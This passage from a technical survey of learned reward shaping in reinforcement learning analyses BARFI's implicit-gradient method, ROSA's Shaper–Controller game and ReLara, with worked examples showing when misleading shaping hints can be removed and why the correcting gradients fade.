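By the implicit function theorem, this formula holds near θ* if the functions are smooth and H is invertible. A measures how a small change in the reward changes the gradient with respect to the policy parameters. H measures how that gradient changes as the parameters move, and the policy settles where these two changes cancel. The formula does not include the updates that led to θ*, so the computer does not have to store them.

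### The two-action task with an entropy bonus

In the two-action task of the previous section, this derivative is zero almost everywhere, because a fully trained policy's choice changes only when the weight crosses 0.5. Gupta and colleagues describe the same problem for rewards in general. They address it by regularizing the inner loop, either by penalizing large policy parameters or by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random.

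With an entropy bonus of 1, the inner loop maximizes

p + 2z(1 − p) − p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of A and θ its logit. The derivative with respect to θ is Δ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2z − θ), which is zero when θ = 1 − 2z. At z = 1 the logit is −1 and p is 0.269. The outer gradient follows in three steps:

- The push is A = −2p(1 − p) = −0.393, and the Hessian is H = −p(1 − p) = −0.197.
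- The response of the logit is −H⁻¹A = −2, which is also the derivative of 1 − 2z.
- The true return changes with the logit at the rate p(1 − p) = 0.197, so the outer gradient is 0.197 × (−2), or about −0.39.

The weight falls, as it should. How far it falls depends on the size of the entropy bonus:

| Entropy bonus | Outer gradient at z = 1 | At z = 0.5 | At z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | −0.50 | −0.39 |
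| 0.25 | −0.14 | −2.0 | −0.14 |
| 0.1 | −0.0009 | −5.0 | −0.0009 |

With a bonus of 1, the gradient is as strong at a weight of zero as at a weight of 1, so the outer loop pushes the weight below zero and inverts the hint. With a bonus of 0.1, the weight practically stays at zero once it gets there, but a weight that starts at 1 also barely moves, and the agent keeps following the bad hint. To switch off a bad hint, a designer therefore needs a bonus large enough to move the weight away from 1 but small enough for it to stop at zero.

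Learned rewards are also specific to the entropy bonus used when learning them. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) use implicit differentiation to learn a reward under which a policy-gradient learner reproduces a set of data. For normally distributed data they solve the problem exactly, and the strength of the best reward is proportional to the entropy bonus.

A fixed bonus also changes the problem. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that solving the problem with a fixed bonus generally gives a suboptimal answer to the original one. They shrink the bonus during training and prove that their algorithm then converges to a stationary point of the original problem, where the outer gradient is zero. By their bounds, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many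 samples with a shrinking bonus, compared with 8 times as many with a fixed one.

### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

For a policy with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, and inverting it exactly takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. BARFI uses an approximation from Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, who developed it for tuning the settings of neural networks. It is based on the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series 1/x = 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + ⋯. At a maximum the eigenvalues of H are negative, so we expand C = −H:

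C⁻¹ = η · [I + (I − ηC) + (I − ηC)² + ⋯]

The scaling factor η has to be small enough for the series to converge, and the algorithm stops after a few terms.

It also never writes out C, because the outer gradient requires only the product of C⁻¹ with one vector, ∂J/∂θ. Each further term of the series takes one more multiplication of a vector by C. Software computes such a *Hessian-vector product* by taking the dot product of the gradient and the vector, then differentiating the result. This takes about as long as an ordinary policy update, so the time and memory for each term grow only linearly with the number of policy and reward parameters.

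In the two-action task with η = 1, the exact outer gradient is −0.393. The series gives −0.077 with one term, −0.139 with two, −0.287 with six and −0.388 with twenty.

Lorraine and colleagues prove that the first i terms of the series give the same derivative as unrolling i gradient steps from the optimum, where *unrolling* means differentiating through each update in turn. Using one term is therefore the same as doing BiPaRS's meta-gradient calculation at a trained policy. BARFI typically uses the series up to order five, which is six terms. Although it takes its derivative at the end of training, it therefore accounts for the policy's response over only about six updates.

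The Neumann series needs less memory than unrolling because it uses the final policy parameters for every term. Gupta and colleagues also built an unrolled version of BARFI that does not require the inner loop to converge. It also learned to control the running robot, but they advise against it because its time and memory use grow with the number of inner updates.

A few terms can be enough. Lorraine and colleagues trained an image classifier while an outer loop learned to distort the training images. Test accuracy was 92.6 per cent without the outer loop, 94.1 with one term, 94.6 with three terms and 94.7 with three unrolled steps, so the first term gave about three quarters of the improvement. This result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where gradients are much noisier than in image classification.

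The choice of η matters more. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) warns that the series can be numerically unstable and that η must be set carefully. The usual choice is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of C. On the grid, BARFI used η = 0.0005, which corresponds to a largest eigenvalue of 2,000. With that η, six terms recover 47 per cent of the policy's response in a direction where the eigenvalue is 200, and 6 per cent where it is 20. The approximation is therefore worst in directions with small eigenvalues, where full training would move the policy furthest.

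Gupta and colleagues' published pseudocode also has a sign error. It expands H where the formula requires −H, so the first term of the expansion is right but the corrections point the wrong way. The error may be only in the printed version.

### When the inner loop has not converged

BARFI makes 15 policy updates between outer steps, each on a single episode, which is far from training to convergence. Gupta and colleagues start each inner loop from the previous policy and argue that a small change in the reward moves the optimum only slightly. If the policy ends up close enough to the optimum, the resulting error is bounded.

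The formula can give the outer gradient the wrong sign when the policy is far from the optimum. Suppose the weight in the two-action task is 1 but the policy still chooses A with probability 0.88, a logit of 2. The inner objective curves upward there, so H is positive (0.135). The exact formula then gives an outer gradient of +0.163, which would raise the weight on a misleading hint. Six terms of the series with η = 1 give −0.186. This sign is correct because every term here has the same sign as the one-update gradient. Truncating the series is therefore less accurate at convergence but safer before it.

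The formula also requires H to be invertible, and it isn't if the parameters can change in some direction without affecting the inner objective. A policy that stores one score per action has such a flat direction in every state, because adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. A penalty on large parameters removes these flat directions, but an entropy bonus does not, since it depends only on the probabilities. The best settings that Gupta and colleagues found included a penalty of 0.25 on the grid and 1 in cart-pole, but none in Mountain Car. The truncated series still returns an answer without the penalty, because it doesn't invert H.

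Constraints on the policy make the problem worse. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) points out that constrained tasks can have several optimal policies, and that the constraints that matter can change as the reward changes. Both obstruct the implicit gradient. The paper's method differentiates the distribution of results that the training algorithm produces, so it does not need a unique optimum.

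BARFI also departs from the ideal inner loop by training on stored episodes without correcting for the fact that older policies generated them. In the two-action task, suppose that half of the stored actions are A and half are B, and there is no regularization. An uncorrected learner strengthens each stored action in proportion to its reward and settles at p = 1/(1 + 2z). With a weight of 0.4, it chooses A only 56 per cent of the time, although A has the higher training reward. Because BARFI reuses stored episodes to compute A and H, it needs only three new episodes for each outer step, to estimate ∂J/∂θ. The proof about flawed updates extends to this bias, so a suitable learned reward could in principle correct it.

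### The penalty on the discount factor

Many combinations of u, w and z lead to the same final policy, including one that ignores the hint altogether. To favour rewards that also speed up learning, BARFI learns the discount factor that the inner loop uses, γ′, and penalizes high values. The outer loop maximizes

J − λγ′

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If γ′ is 0.5, the reward of 100 at the goal is worth only 0.78 to an agent at the start of the grid. Such an agent learns much more easily if the moves along the way earn rewards of their own, and those rewards have to point toward the goal or J will suffer. A simpler penalty on sparse rewards would not achieve this. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a reward of −1 in every state except the goal, which arrives at every step but does not tell the agent where to go.

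A lower discount factor can also make a hint less harmful. For an agent that has just entered the centre of the grid, circling is the better choice only if the bonus exceeds 100γ′²(1 − γ′²). That threshold is 1.95 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 25 at 0.7. The centre bonus therefore stops being misleading at weights below 0.039 when the discount factor is 0.99, but below about 0.5 when it is 0.7, so even a fairly large shaping weight does not mean that the hint is still harmful.

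The discount factor γ′ fell during training in all three tasks where BARFI learned it. The penalty on γ′ can also outweigh a loss of true reward in the outer loop. In Mountain Car, the true reward is 1 for reaching the top of a hill, and λ was 0.25. Lowering γ′ from 0.99 to 0.49 would reduce the penalty by 0.125, enough to offset a drop of up to 12.5 percentage points in the success rate.

### Warm-up and the choice of settings

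Before its first outer step, BARFI warms up by training its policy on the plain sum of the true reward and the hint. On the grid, it collects 150 episodes and makes 165 policy updates on them. This brings the policy closer to convergence, which the implicit gradient requires, but it also gives a misleading hint its full effect at the start. If the resulting policy never reaches the goal in the new episodes, the estimated outer gradient is zero, and recovery depends on the policy's remaining randomness.

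Gupta and colleagues tested how sensitive BARFI is to its settings on the grid with the misleading centre bonus, using 50 runs for each value. The step sizes for the policy and the reward had a large effect. The strength of the regularization mattered little, although larger discount penalties did somewhat better. A Neumann order of about five worked well, but five was the highest order they tried, so more terms might have helped.

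The test provides even less evidence about how long to train the inner loop, because the number of inner updates was always five times the number of new episodes per outer step. A longer inner loop would bring the policy closer to convergence, while more episodes would reduce the noise in the outer gradient, and the results cannot separate these effects.

### Doing without the Hessian

Since 2024, several research groups have published methods that avoid the Hessian when the inner loop has an entropy bonus. One approach starts from a formula for the best policy. With a bonus of size τ, that policy satisfies

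log π(s, a) = (Q̃(s, a) − Ṽ(s)) / τ

where Q̃ and Ṽ are the best achievable values of the action and the state under the training reward, including the bonus. Differentiating this equation gives the policy's response to φ directly. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, show that the derivative of Ṽ is the expected discounted sum of the derivatives of future rewards. An agent can therefore learn it like an ordinary value estimate, with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward.

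For the shaping weight of a single state, that derivative is the hint in that state and zero everywhere else. The method therefore estimates how much of that hint the agent will collect after each action and compares it with the average over actions. In the two-action task with z = 1 and τ = 1, the agent collects none of the hint after action A and 2 after B, and the average is 1.462, so the log-probability of A changes at a rate of −1.462. Multiplying by p = 0.269 gives −0.393, the same outer gradient as before, without computing a Hessian.

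Yang and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions. Saxena and colleagues extend the idea to continuous states and actions, and to policies that cannot represent the ideal solution exactly. The error grows with the mismatch. They also prove that halving the error takes about 4 times as many samples, compared with 8 times for the best earlier method. Yang and colleagues list reward shaping among the applications of their method, but their experiments learn rewards from preference labels, without a designer's hint.

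## A second player that decides when to add shaping

*Learning to Shape Rewards Using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) presents ROSA ("Reinforcement Learning Optimising Shaping Algorithm"), in which a second reinforcement-learning agent, the *Shaper*, does the shaping. The Shaper learns by trial and error at the same time as the *Controller*, the agent that performs the task. Unlike BiPaRS and BARFI, ROSA does not calculate how a small change in the shaping would change the policy. An earlier version of the work is *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Switching Controls* (2021).

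In ROSA, the Shaper builds its own shaping rewards without a designer's hint, because the aim was to remove the need for human knowledge. The Shaper also learns in which states the Controller should receive shaping. A designer could use the same kind of learned switch to turn a human-supplied hint on or off in each state.

Mguni and colleagues contrast ROSA with BiPaRS, but they overstate the difference by saying that BiPaRS needs a useful shaping reward to begin with. BiPaRS does need a shaping reward, but in cart-pole it also coped with a harmful one by making the weights negative.

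### One step of the game

ROSA is a *Markov game*, a task in which several agents with separate rewards act in the same environment. The Shaper has two policies. One decides whether to switch shaping on in the current state, and the other chooses a number that sets the size of the shaping reward. A time step goes as follows:

1. Both players observe the state.
2. The Controller chooses its action.
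3. The Shaper decides whether to activate shaping.
4. If shaping is off, the Controller receives only the true reward. If it is on, the Shaper chooses its number, and the Controller receives the true reward plus a shaping reward computed from that number.
5. The environment moves to the next state, which depends on the Controller's action but not on the Shaper's.

Once shaping is on, it ends with probability p at each following step. The Shaper therefore learns where to start shaping but cannot control where it stops. If p is 0.5, shaping lasts two steps on average and often continues into a state that the Shaper did not choose.

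The switch makes the Shaper's problem smaller than the Controller's. On the five-by-five grid, the Controller compares four moves in each of 25 squares, or 100 combinations, while the Shaper's switch has two settings per square, or 50. In the experiments, Mguni and colleagues shrank the problem further by giving the Shaper a single number to choose from. The Shaper then has no choice of size, so it mostly learns when to use the switch. The 2021 version is inconsistent about the single number, because other passages list sets of several numbers, starting at 0 or 1.

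### What the Shaper is rewarded for

The Shaper maximizes the expected discounted sum of

r + I · F − c + L

Here r is the true reward, F is the shaping reward, and I is 1 while shaping is on and 0 otherwise. The first two terms together are the Controller's reward. The penalty c applies only at steps where the Shaper switches shaping on, and L is a bonus for reaching states that the Controller has rarely visited.

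The cost c stops the Shaper from switching on everywhere, because an activation is worthwhile only if it raises the rest of the sum by more than c. The published formula sets the cost at 1 per activation, but it is adjustable in the experiments.

One version of ROSA computes the novelty bonus with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first one's output. Its prediction error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the Controller returns to them. ROSA gives the bonus only to the Shaper. Other methods give such a bonus directly to the agent that performs the task, which can draw it towards states that are new but useless. ROSA's Red-Herring Maze tests for this failure.

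The players share most of their rewards in the objective above, so ROSA is not a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent* (Ma, Sima and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly describes it as zero-sum.

### Why the shaping should cancel

Write a_t for the Shaper's number at step t. The shaping reward is the current number minus the previous one divided by the discount factor:

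F = a_t − a_{t−1} / γ

The discounted sum over an episode cancels in pairs, because the division by γ undoes one step of discounting:

a₀ + γ(a₁ − a₀/γ) + γ²(a₂ − a₁/γ) + … = a₀ + (γa₁ − a₀) + (γ²a₂ − γa₁) + … = 0

The Shaper adds a number to the reward at one step and subtracts that number, divided by the discount factor, at the next. This is potential-based shaping with the Shaper's number as the potential and each shaping reward added one step later. The number does not have to be a fixed function of the state, because the same number is used in both the addition and the subtraction.

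Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the Shaper's numbers are 0, 1 and 0. The last column of the table shows what happens if shaping is already off at step 2.

| Step | Shaper's number | Shaping reward | Discounted | Discounted, with shaping off at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.11 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | 0.9 |

### The missing repayment

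The last column shows what the published objective implies. Mguni and colleagues require the Shaper's number to be zero at the steps where shaping turns on and off, as in the example. But the objective multiplies the shaping reward by I, which is already 0 at the step where shaping turns off, so the Controller keeps the 0.9.

The invariance proof in the appendix of *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Switching Controls* includes the repayment at the switch-off step, which makes the sum zero. The objective as written omits this repayment, so every stretch of shaping leaves the Controller with the last nonzero number, discounted to the step at which it applied.

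If the Shaper always chooses 1 and shaping ends with probability 0.5 at each step, the leftover makes an activation worth 0.41 to the Controller on average at a discount factor of 0.9. The Controller may take a detour to reach a state where it can earn that reward, which is the same problem the raw bonus for the centre square caused. An episode that ends while shaping is on produces a similar leftover.

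The pseudocode has a different problem because it gives the Controller γa_{t+1} − a_t while shaping is on, without requiring the Shaper's numbers to be zero when shaping starts or stops. If the Shaper can only choose 1, the Controller receives γ − 1 at every step with shaping on, or −0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99. The shaping rewards from an activation don't cancel in either version. They add up to a small gain for the Controller under the objective and a small loss under the pseudocode.

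Subtracting a_{t−1}/γ from the Controller's reward at the step where shaping turns off, and doing the same when an episode ends, restores policy invariance. However, the exact cancellation also leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, and ROSA's experiments train the Controller with PPO, a policy-gradient method. The shaping can still affect PPO through errors in its value estimates, or by adding noise that happens to help exploration. Without this correction, the shaping can guide the Controller toward better or worse policies.

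### What the propositions claim

The two parts of Proposition 1 are policy invariance and the claim that the Shaper's best policy maximizes the Controller's true return. Both depend on the cancellation, so they hold for the repaired shaping reward but not in general for the one in the published objective.

The appendix lists seven assumptions, including that the environment settles into a stable long-run pattern, that rewards do not grow too fast, that the Shaper activates shaping only a finite number of times, and that the novelty bonus falls to zero once the Controller has visited a state often enough. The limit on activations restricts how often the Controller can collect the leftover, but does not remove the leftover itself.

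Proposition 2 concerns learning speed. According to the proposition, there is a finite N such that after any m ≥ N rounds of learning, the Controller's policy earns at least as much true return as the policy the same learner would have reached in m rounds without the Shaper.

This is a weak claim about speed because N can be any number. In the two-action task from the section on BiPaRS, an agent given a misleading hint stayed behind an unshaped one for 20 rounds before it moved ahead. That satisfies the claim with N = 21, and a delay of a million rounds would also satisfy it with a larger N. "At least as much" also allows a tie, so a Shaper that does nothing satisfies the claim too. Mguni and colleagues concede in a footnote that no method can guarantee a strict improvement on every task, since some tasks do not need shaping.

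The proof does not establish even this much. It relies on both learners reaching the best policy in the limit, where they earn the same return. This shows only that the gap between their returns tends to zero, and the shaped learner could still be behind in every round. For example, if the unshaped learner earns 1 − 1/m after m rounds and the shaped one earns 1 − 2/m, both returns approach 1, but the shaped learner always earns less and takes twice as long to reach any given return.

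According to the convergence theorem, the two players' learning settles at a stable point of the game, where neither can do better by changing its policy alone. Convergence is difficult because each player's rewards keep shifting as the other learns, and Mguni and colleagues point out that building a shaping reward during training can itself prevent it. In 2026, Bahrpeyma still lists the relationship between the speed of shaping adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved. ROSA's experiments use neural networks trained with PPO, for which proofs of this kind do not generally hold.

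At the stable point, shaping should be off in every state. Suppose that the Controller has learned the best policy, that the shaping rewards cancel, and that the novelty bonus has faded. The Shaper then cannot raise the return, and each activation carries a penalty, so its best choice is never to switch shaping on. Any benefit from shaping must come earlier, during learning, which the theorem does not measure.

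### How the Shaper gets credit for its choices

The Shaper also learns with PPO, which collects a batch of experience under fixed policies and then updates them. Shaping changes the Controller's behaviour only after an update, and it doesn't directly affect the environment. The true rewards and novelty bonuses in a batch would therefore be the same on average whatever the Shaper did.

BiPaRS works around the same obstacle by estimating how the policy would respond to different weights. ROSA does not estimate this. Within a batch, its Shaper can influence only the shaping reward and the switching cost.

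If the shaping cancels exactly, only the cost remains, and the Shaper should learn not to switch on, well before the Controller has mastered the task. If the final cancelling term is missing, the Shaper can gain from switching on without helping the Controller learn. For example, an activation that leaves 0.41 of shaping reward uncancelled is a net gain to the Shaper at a cost of 0.1, but would be a net loss at the published cost of 1.

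ROSA may still help in practice. The Controller does change between batches, and shaping that fails to cancel can push it into unfamiliar parts of the environment. ROSA also outscored several rival methods in games. But Mguni and colleagues' definition of the game between the Shaper and the Controller doesn't explain how the Shaper would learn which states need shaping, so the maps of where it adds shaping are weak evidence that it has identified those states.

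### The switching cost

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Switching Controls* tests how the results depend on the cost per activation and finds a useful range of about 0.01 to 0.1. A lower cost makes the Shaper less selective, and a higher one discourages it from switching on at all. This tenfold range is reasonably forgiving, but it depends on the scale of the rewards. If the reward for success is 1, a cost of 0.1 means an activation must add a tenth of the value of success to be worthwhile. On the grid, where the reward for reaching the goal is 100, the corresponding range would be 1 to 10.

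The same work includes an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. Without the switch, the Shaper adds rewards in every state, and the Controller learns more slowly. The work attributes this to the switch leaving the Shaper with fewer states to learn about. That explanation fits only if the Shaper had several numbers to choose from. If it had only one, it had nothing to decide once the switch was removed, and the ablation compared a learned switch with shaping that was always on.

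### Putting the switch on a designer's hint

The simplest way to apply the switch to a human-supplied hint f is to train the Controller on r + I · f. This resembles BiPaRS with a shaping weight that can only be 0 or 1. The agent can use the hint in a state or ignore it, but cannot shrink or invert it. This is enough to stop the circling on the grid, because the path to the goal is easy to learn without the centre bonus. However, the agent cannot benefit from a hint that helps only when scaled down to a fiftieth of its size.

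The Shaper's objective would also have to change. In ROSA it includes the shaping reward, which does no harm if the shaping rewards cancel, but raw hints don't cancel. A Shaper rewarded with r + I · f would receive far more reward when the Controller circles the centre than when it walks to the goal, so it would learn to leave the misleading hint on. The Shaper must therefore maximise the true reward alone, as the outer loop in BiPaRS does.

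It would also have to determine how a switch setting affects what the Controller learns. This requires either retraining the Controller under each setting or estimating the outer gradient, which ROSA avoids computing.

The cost per activation is the most useful idea to keep. In BiPaRS, nothing pushes a weight towards zero when the hint makes no difference to the true return, so a useless hint can stay in the reward indefinitely. With a cost, the Shaper leaves a hint off by default and has reason to turn it on only in states where the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The drawback is that the Shaper will also drop hints that help by less than the cost, or by too little to detect in noisy returns.

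### Teams of agents and separate reward agents

*LIGS* (2021) applies the switch to teams of agents. A single extra learner, the Generator, watches the team and adds rewards that encourage its members to coordinate. It uses ROSA's switch and shaping formula, with 1 as its only number, and the same rule that the number is zero when shaping goes on or off, so the question about the last repayment applies here too. The paper's performance theorem guarantees a "weakly higher" return, which again allows a tie. The tests in the strategy game StarCraft used three random seeds, too few to separate small differences from luck.

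Later work on teams has not always aimed for invariance. *ARMS* (2026) lets the learned reward either supplement or replace each agent's true reward, and notes that this may change the learned policy.

For single agents, Ma, Sima and colleagues took the idea of a second learner in another direction with ReLara ("Reinforcement Learning with an Assistant Reward Agent"). Their *reward agent* has no switch. At every step it observes the state and the action of the agent performing the task, called the policy agent, and suggests a reward within a fixed range. The policy agent trains on

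r + β · (suggested reward)

where β is a constant between 0 and 1 that the experimenters choose. The reward agent trains on the true reward alone, so it gains nothing from its own suggestions.

Ma and colleagues also define the game so that a suggestion can affect later true rewards by changing how the policy agent behaves. They do this by including the policy agent and its parameters, which change with each update, in the reward agent's environment. The pseudocode loses much of this connection because it stores each suggestion for training the reward agent but trains the policy agent on new suggestions from the latest version of the reward agent. The reward agent is therefore credited with the results of suggestions that the policy agent never trained on.

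ReLara's design does not guarantee policy invariance, because the suggested rewards need not cancel. Ma and colleagues argue that it preserves the optimal policy because the reward agent is trained to maximize only the true reward, but they do not prove that the two agents converge.

ReLara's developers tested it on ten simulated control tasks that give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, such as making a four-legged robot stand or pushing a block to a target. ReLara had a higher average return than ROSA on all ten. PPO without any shaping also beat ROSA on six, tied on one and lost on three. When a robot arm had to reach a random point, PPO averaged 110 and ROSA 0.3. These figures are averages over all of training, up to a million steps, and ReLara's developers may have tuned ROSA less carefully than its inventors would have. The results are compatible with Proposition 2, which sets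 no limit on how long ROSA may take to catch up, but they show that the proposition guarantees little when training time is limited.

Ma and colleagues also tested variations of ReLara. A β of 0.2 or 0.3 often worked best, and larger values made the results more variable. Using the reward agent only in the second half of training delayed learning, while using it only in the first half made later performance less steady. The reward agent's early suggestions are random, which Ma and colleagues say makes the policy agent try more varied behaviour. If so, part of the early benefit comes from noise and is not evidence that the reward agent can identify useful states.

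Two follow-ups also appeared in 2024. Ma, Luo and colleagues' *Knowledge Sharing and Transfer via Centralized Reward Agent for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* uses one reward agent for several tasks so that what it learns on one can help with another. *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* replaces the reward agent, on the grounds that a second neural-network learner needs more iterations to converge. ReLara still did better than this method on the robot-arm task with a random target, where its access to the chosen action gave it an advantage.

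ReLara depends on the true reward being sparse. Ma and colleagues warn that a reward agent may be redundant or even harmful when the true reward is already frequent and informative. For example, if a humanoid robot learning to stand up already earns reward for its height, the reward agent's suggestions could slow its early training.

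## What the mathematics guarantees about removing bad hints

Learned weights should not leave an agent worse off than training without the hint, provided the outer loop can set every shaping weight to zero and finds the best weights available. Setting them all to zero restores the true reward, so an agent trained with those weights learns what it would have learned without the hint. The outer loop ranks weights by the true return they lead to, so the best weights do at least as well as zero weights.

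Write θ*(φ) for the policy parameters that the inner loop reaches under the weights φ, and φ₀ for the setting that makes every weight zero. Then

max over φ of J(θ*(φ)) ≥ J(θ*(φ₀)) = max over θ of J(θ)

The guarantee holds for any number of hints, however bad, if the weight function can output zero everywhere, the inner loop solves its problem exactly, and the outer loop finds the global optimum. Only the first condition is easy to meet. BiPaRS meets it, and BARFI does too if it can also set its free term to 0 and its weight on the true reward to 1.

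### Why the best weights only tie

The right-hand side of the formula is the highest true return that any available policy can earn. The left-hand side cannot exceed it, so the two are equal. With an exact inner loop, zero weight is already optimal, and even the best hint can only match it. Every weight below 0.5 ties with zero weight in the two-action task, where the hint rewards the wrong action, as does every weight below 0.039 on the grid.

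The objective therefore ignores learning speed. A hint that cuts training from a million episodes to a thousand scores the same as no hint, because both agents end up with the same policy. BARFI's discount penalty is one way to make the objective account for speed. BiPaRS also favors faster learning, though not by design, because its one-update gradient follows the improvement from the next update instead of the final result. Both methods therefore depart from the problem that the zero-weight argument covers.

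*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* scores the weights by the average result of a training run of fixed length, which fits the designer's purpose better. The zero-weight argument still applies, so the best weights do at least as well, on average, as a run of the same length without the hint. A hint that speeds up learning scores higher under this objective because the policy has improved more by the end of the run.

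However, this comparison leaves out the training needed to find the weights. The method restarts training from the same initial policy at every outer step, and an agent without a hint could have used those episodes to train. BiPaRS and BARFI avoid the restarts by training one policy throughout, but a bad early weight then affects that policy. Even after the weight is set to zero and the hint no longer changes the reward, the agent has to undo what it learned from the hint.

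### Weights that nothing determines

Where the hint is zero, its weight has no effect and can take any value. In practice, the weight also doesn't matter in states the agent never visits. The outer gradient of Hu and colleagues includes only states and actions that the agent sampled, so the weight for an unvisited state receives no direct update. It keeps its starting value if the weights are stored in a table, but if a neural network produces them, it changes as a side effect of updates for other states.

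If the weights start at 1 and a closed door keeps the agent out of half the grid during training, the weights in that half will stay at 1. This looks as if training had found the hint useful there. If the designer later opens the door and training continues, a misleading hint behind it acts at full strength.

Even in states that the agent visits often, a wide range of weights may give the same true return. On the grid, the centre bonus can have any weight from 0.039 down to −5 or lower without changing the true return, because a penalty on the centre only makes the agent take another shortest path. So a learned weight of −2 is not evidence that the hint is worse than one with a weight of 0.01.

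Many convergence proofs rule out unvisited states by assumption. Zeng and colleagues, for example, require every state to have some chance of being the starting state. The grid doesn't meet this condition, because every episode starts in the bottom left corner. In a simulator the designer can start episodes in random squares, which is much harder with a physical robot. Random starts don't help with the weights where the hint is zero, but those weights are harmless as long as the hint stays zero.

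### How the correcting signal fades

The signal to remove a hint gets weaker the more the hint has already misled the agent. The table shows BiPaRS's one-update outer gradient in the two-action task, at a weight of 1, for policies that choose the right action, A, with different probabilities.

| Probability of A | Outer gradient | Reduction from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.123 | |
| 0.1 | −0.015 | 8 times |
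| 0.01 | −0.00019 | about 600 times |
| 0.001 | −0.000002 | about 60,000 times |

The gradient shrinks this fast because it is the product of two factors, each proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent tries A. The first factor is how much the weight affects the agent's update, and the second is how much a small shift in the policy changes the true return. Both are small when the agent rarely tries A, and the gradient falls with the square of p(1 − p).

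Every gradient in the table has the right sign, but this does not mean that the agent recovers. While the weight falls, the policy gets worse, and the two changes slow down together. With small policy steps, p changes in each round in proportion to [p(1 − p)]²(1 − 2z), and the weight z changes in proportion to −2[p(1 − p)]². The squared factor cancels when one divides the first by the second. For an outer step size of 1 and a weight that starts at 1, this gives

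p = p₀ − z(1 − z)/2

where p₀ is the starting probability of A. Bringing the weight down to 0.5, where the hint stops doing harm, therefore costs the agent 0.125 of its probability of choosing A. An agent that starts above one in eight gets through and recovers. An agent that starts at 1 per cent runs out when the weight has fallen only to 0.98. It settles on the wrong action and stays there, although the gradients are exact. An outer step size above 12.5 would save it, but would also magnify the noise in sampled gradients by the same factor.

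Sampling makes the problem worse. If the agent chooses A in 1 per cent of episodes, 37 per cent of 100-episode batches contain no A. No episode in such a batch earns true reward, so an outer gradient estimated from the sampled returns is exactly zero.

On the grid, an agent that steps back and forth between the centre and the square above it needs three more moves to reach the goal. If it makes each suitable move with a probability of 1 per cent, it succeeds in about three attempts in a million. A learned value estimate may reflect earlier successes, but only if there were some. Tasks that reward only success are the most vulnerable to this problem. In the cart-pole task of Hu and colleagues, the agent loses 1 when the pole falls. Discounting makes this penalty smaller for later falls, so even failures provide information to the outer loop.

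The outer gradient fades even when the inner loop is solved exactly. In the BARFI calculation, reducing the entropy bonus from 1 to 0.1 shrank the exact outer gradient at a weight of 1 from about −0.39 to −0.0009. In Yang and colleagues' formula, dividing by a smaller bonus raises the policy's response, but the exponential fall in the probability of A far outweighs this increase.

With exact gradients, the weight would still come down eventually, because the gradient grows as the weight falls. At an outer step size of 1, falling from 1 to 0.5 takes just under 60 outer steps with a bonus of 0.1 and about 300,000 with a bonus of 0.05. With sampled gradients, the weight is less likely to come down. At a bonus of 0.1, the fully trained agent tries A about once in 22,000 episodes, so a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no A about 96 per cent of the time.

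### Short-horizon bias

An outer gradient can also be large and point the wrong way for the long term. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studies outer loops that tune the learning rate, the step size in ordinary neural-network training. Such a loop usually evaluates the learning rate over far fewer updates than the full training run contains.

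They analysed a valley that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, where the learner has only noisy estimates of the slope. Large steps make the learner bounce between the steep sides. Smaller steps stop the bouncing and lower the error immediately, so an outer loop that optimises only one step ahead reduces the step size. But the learner then moves slowly along the shallow directions, where most of the remaining progress lies.

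To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the curvature is 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the shallow one. The learner is 10 units from the bottom in the shallow direction and has nearly settled in the steep one, with a mean squared distance of 0.01. If the noise has a variance of 1 in the steep direction and 100 in the shallow one, the best step size for the next update alone is about 0.02. At that size, halving the shallow distance takes about 3,500 updates, compared with about 140 at a step size of 0.5. Reducing the step size afterwards removes the extra bouncing from the larger steps.

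In experiments on real networks, Wu and colleagues found that outer loops with a horizon of 100 updates chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small. The bias disappears in their model if there is no noise, or if the learner uses no momentum and all directions have the same curvature and noise, but reinforcement learning rarely meets either condition.

They did not study shaping weights, but the same conflict can arise with them. Suppose a hint rewards an agent for fetching the key to a room with a large reward. The agent has not yet learned to use the door, so one update towards the key only takes it away from the small rewards it already collects. A one-update outer gradient would lower the weight on this hint, even though the hint would have increased reward later. It could also raise the weight on a hint that brings a quick gain but no further progress. A weight near zero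 after BiPaRS training can therefore mean that a hint was either bad or slow to help.

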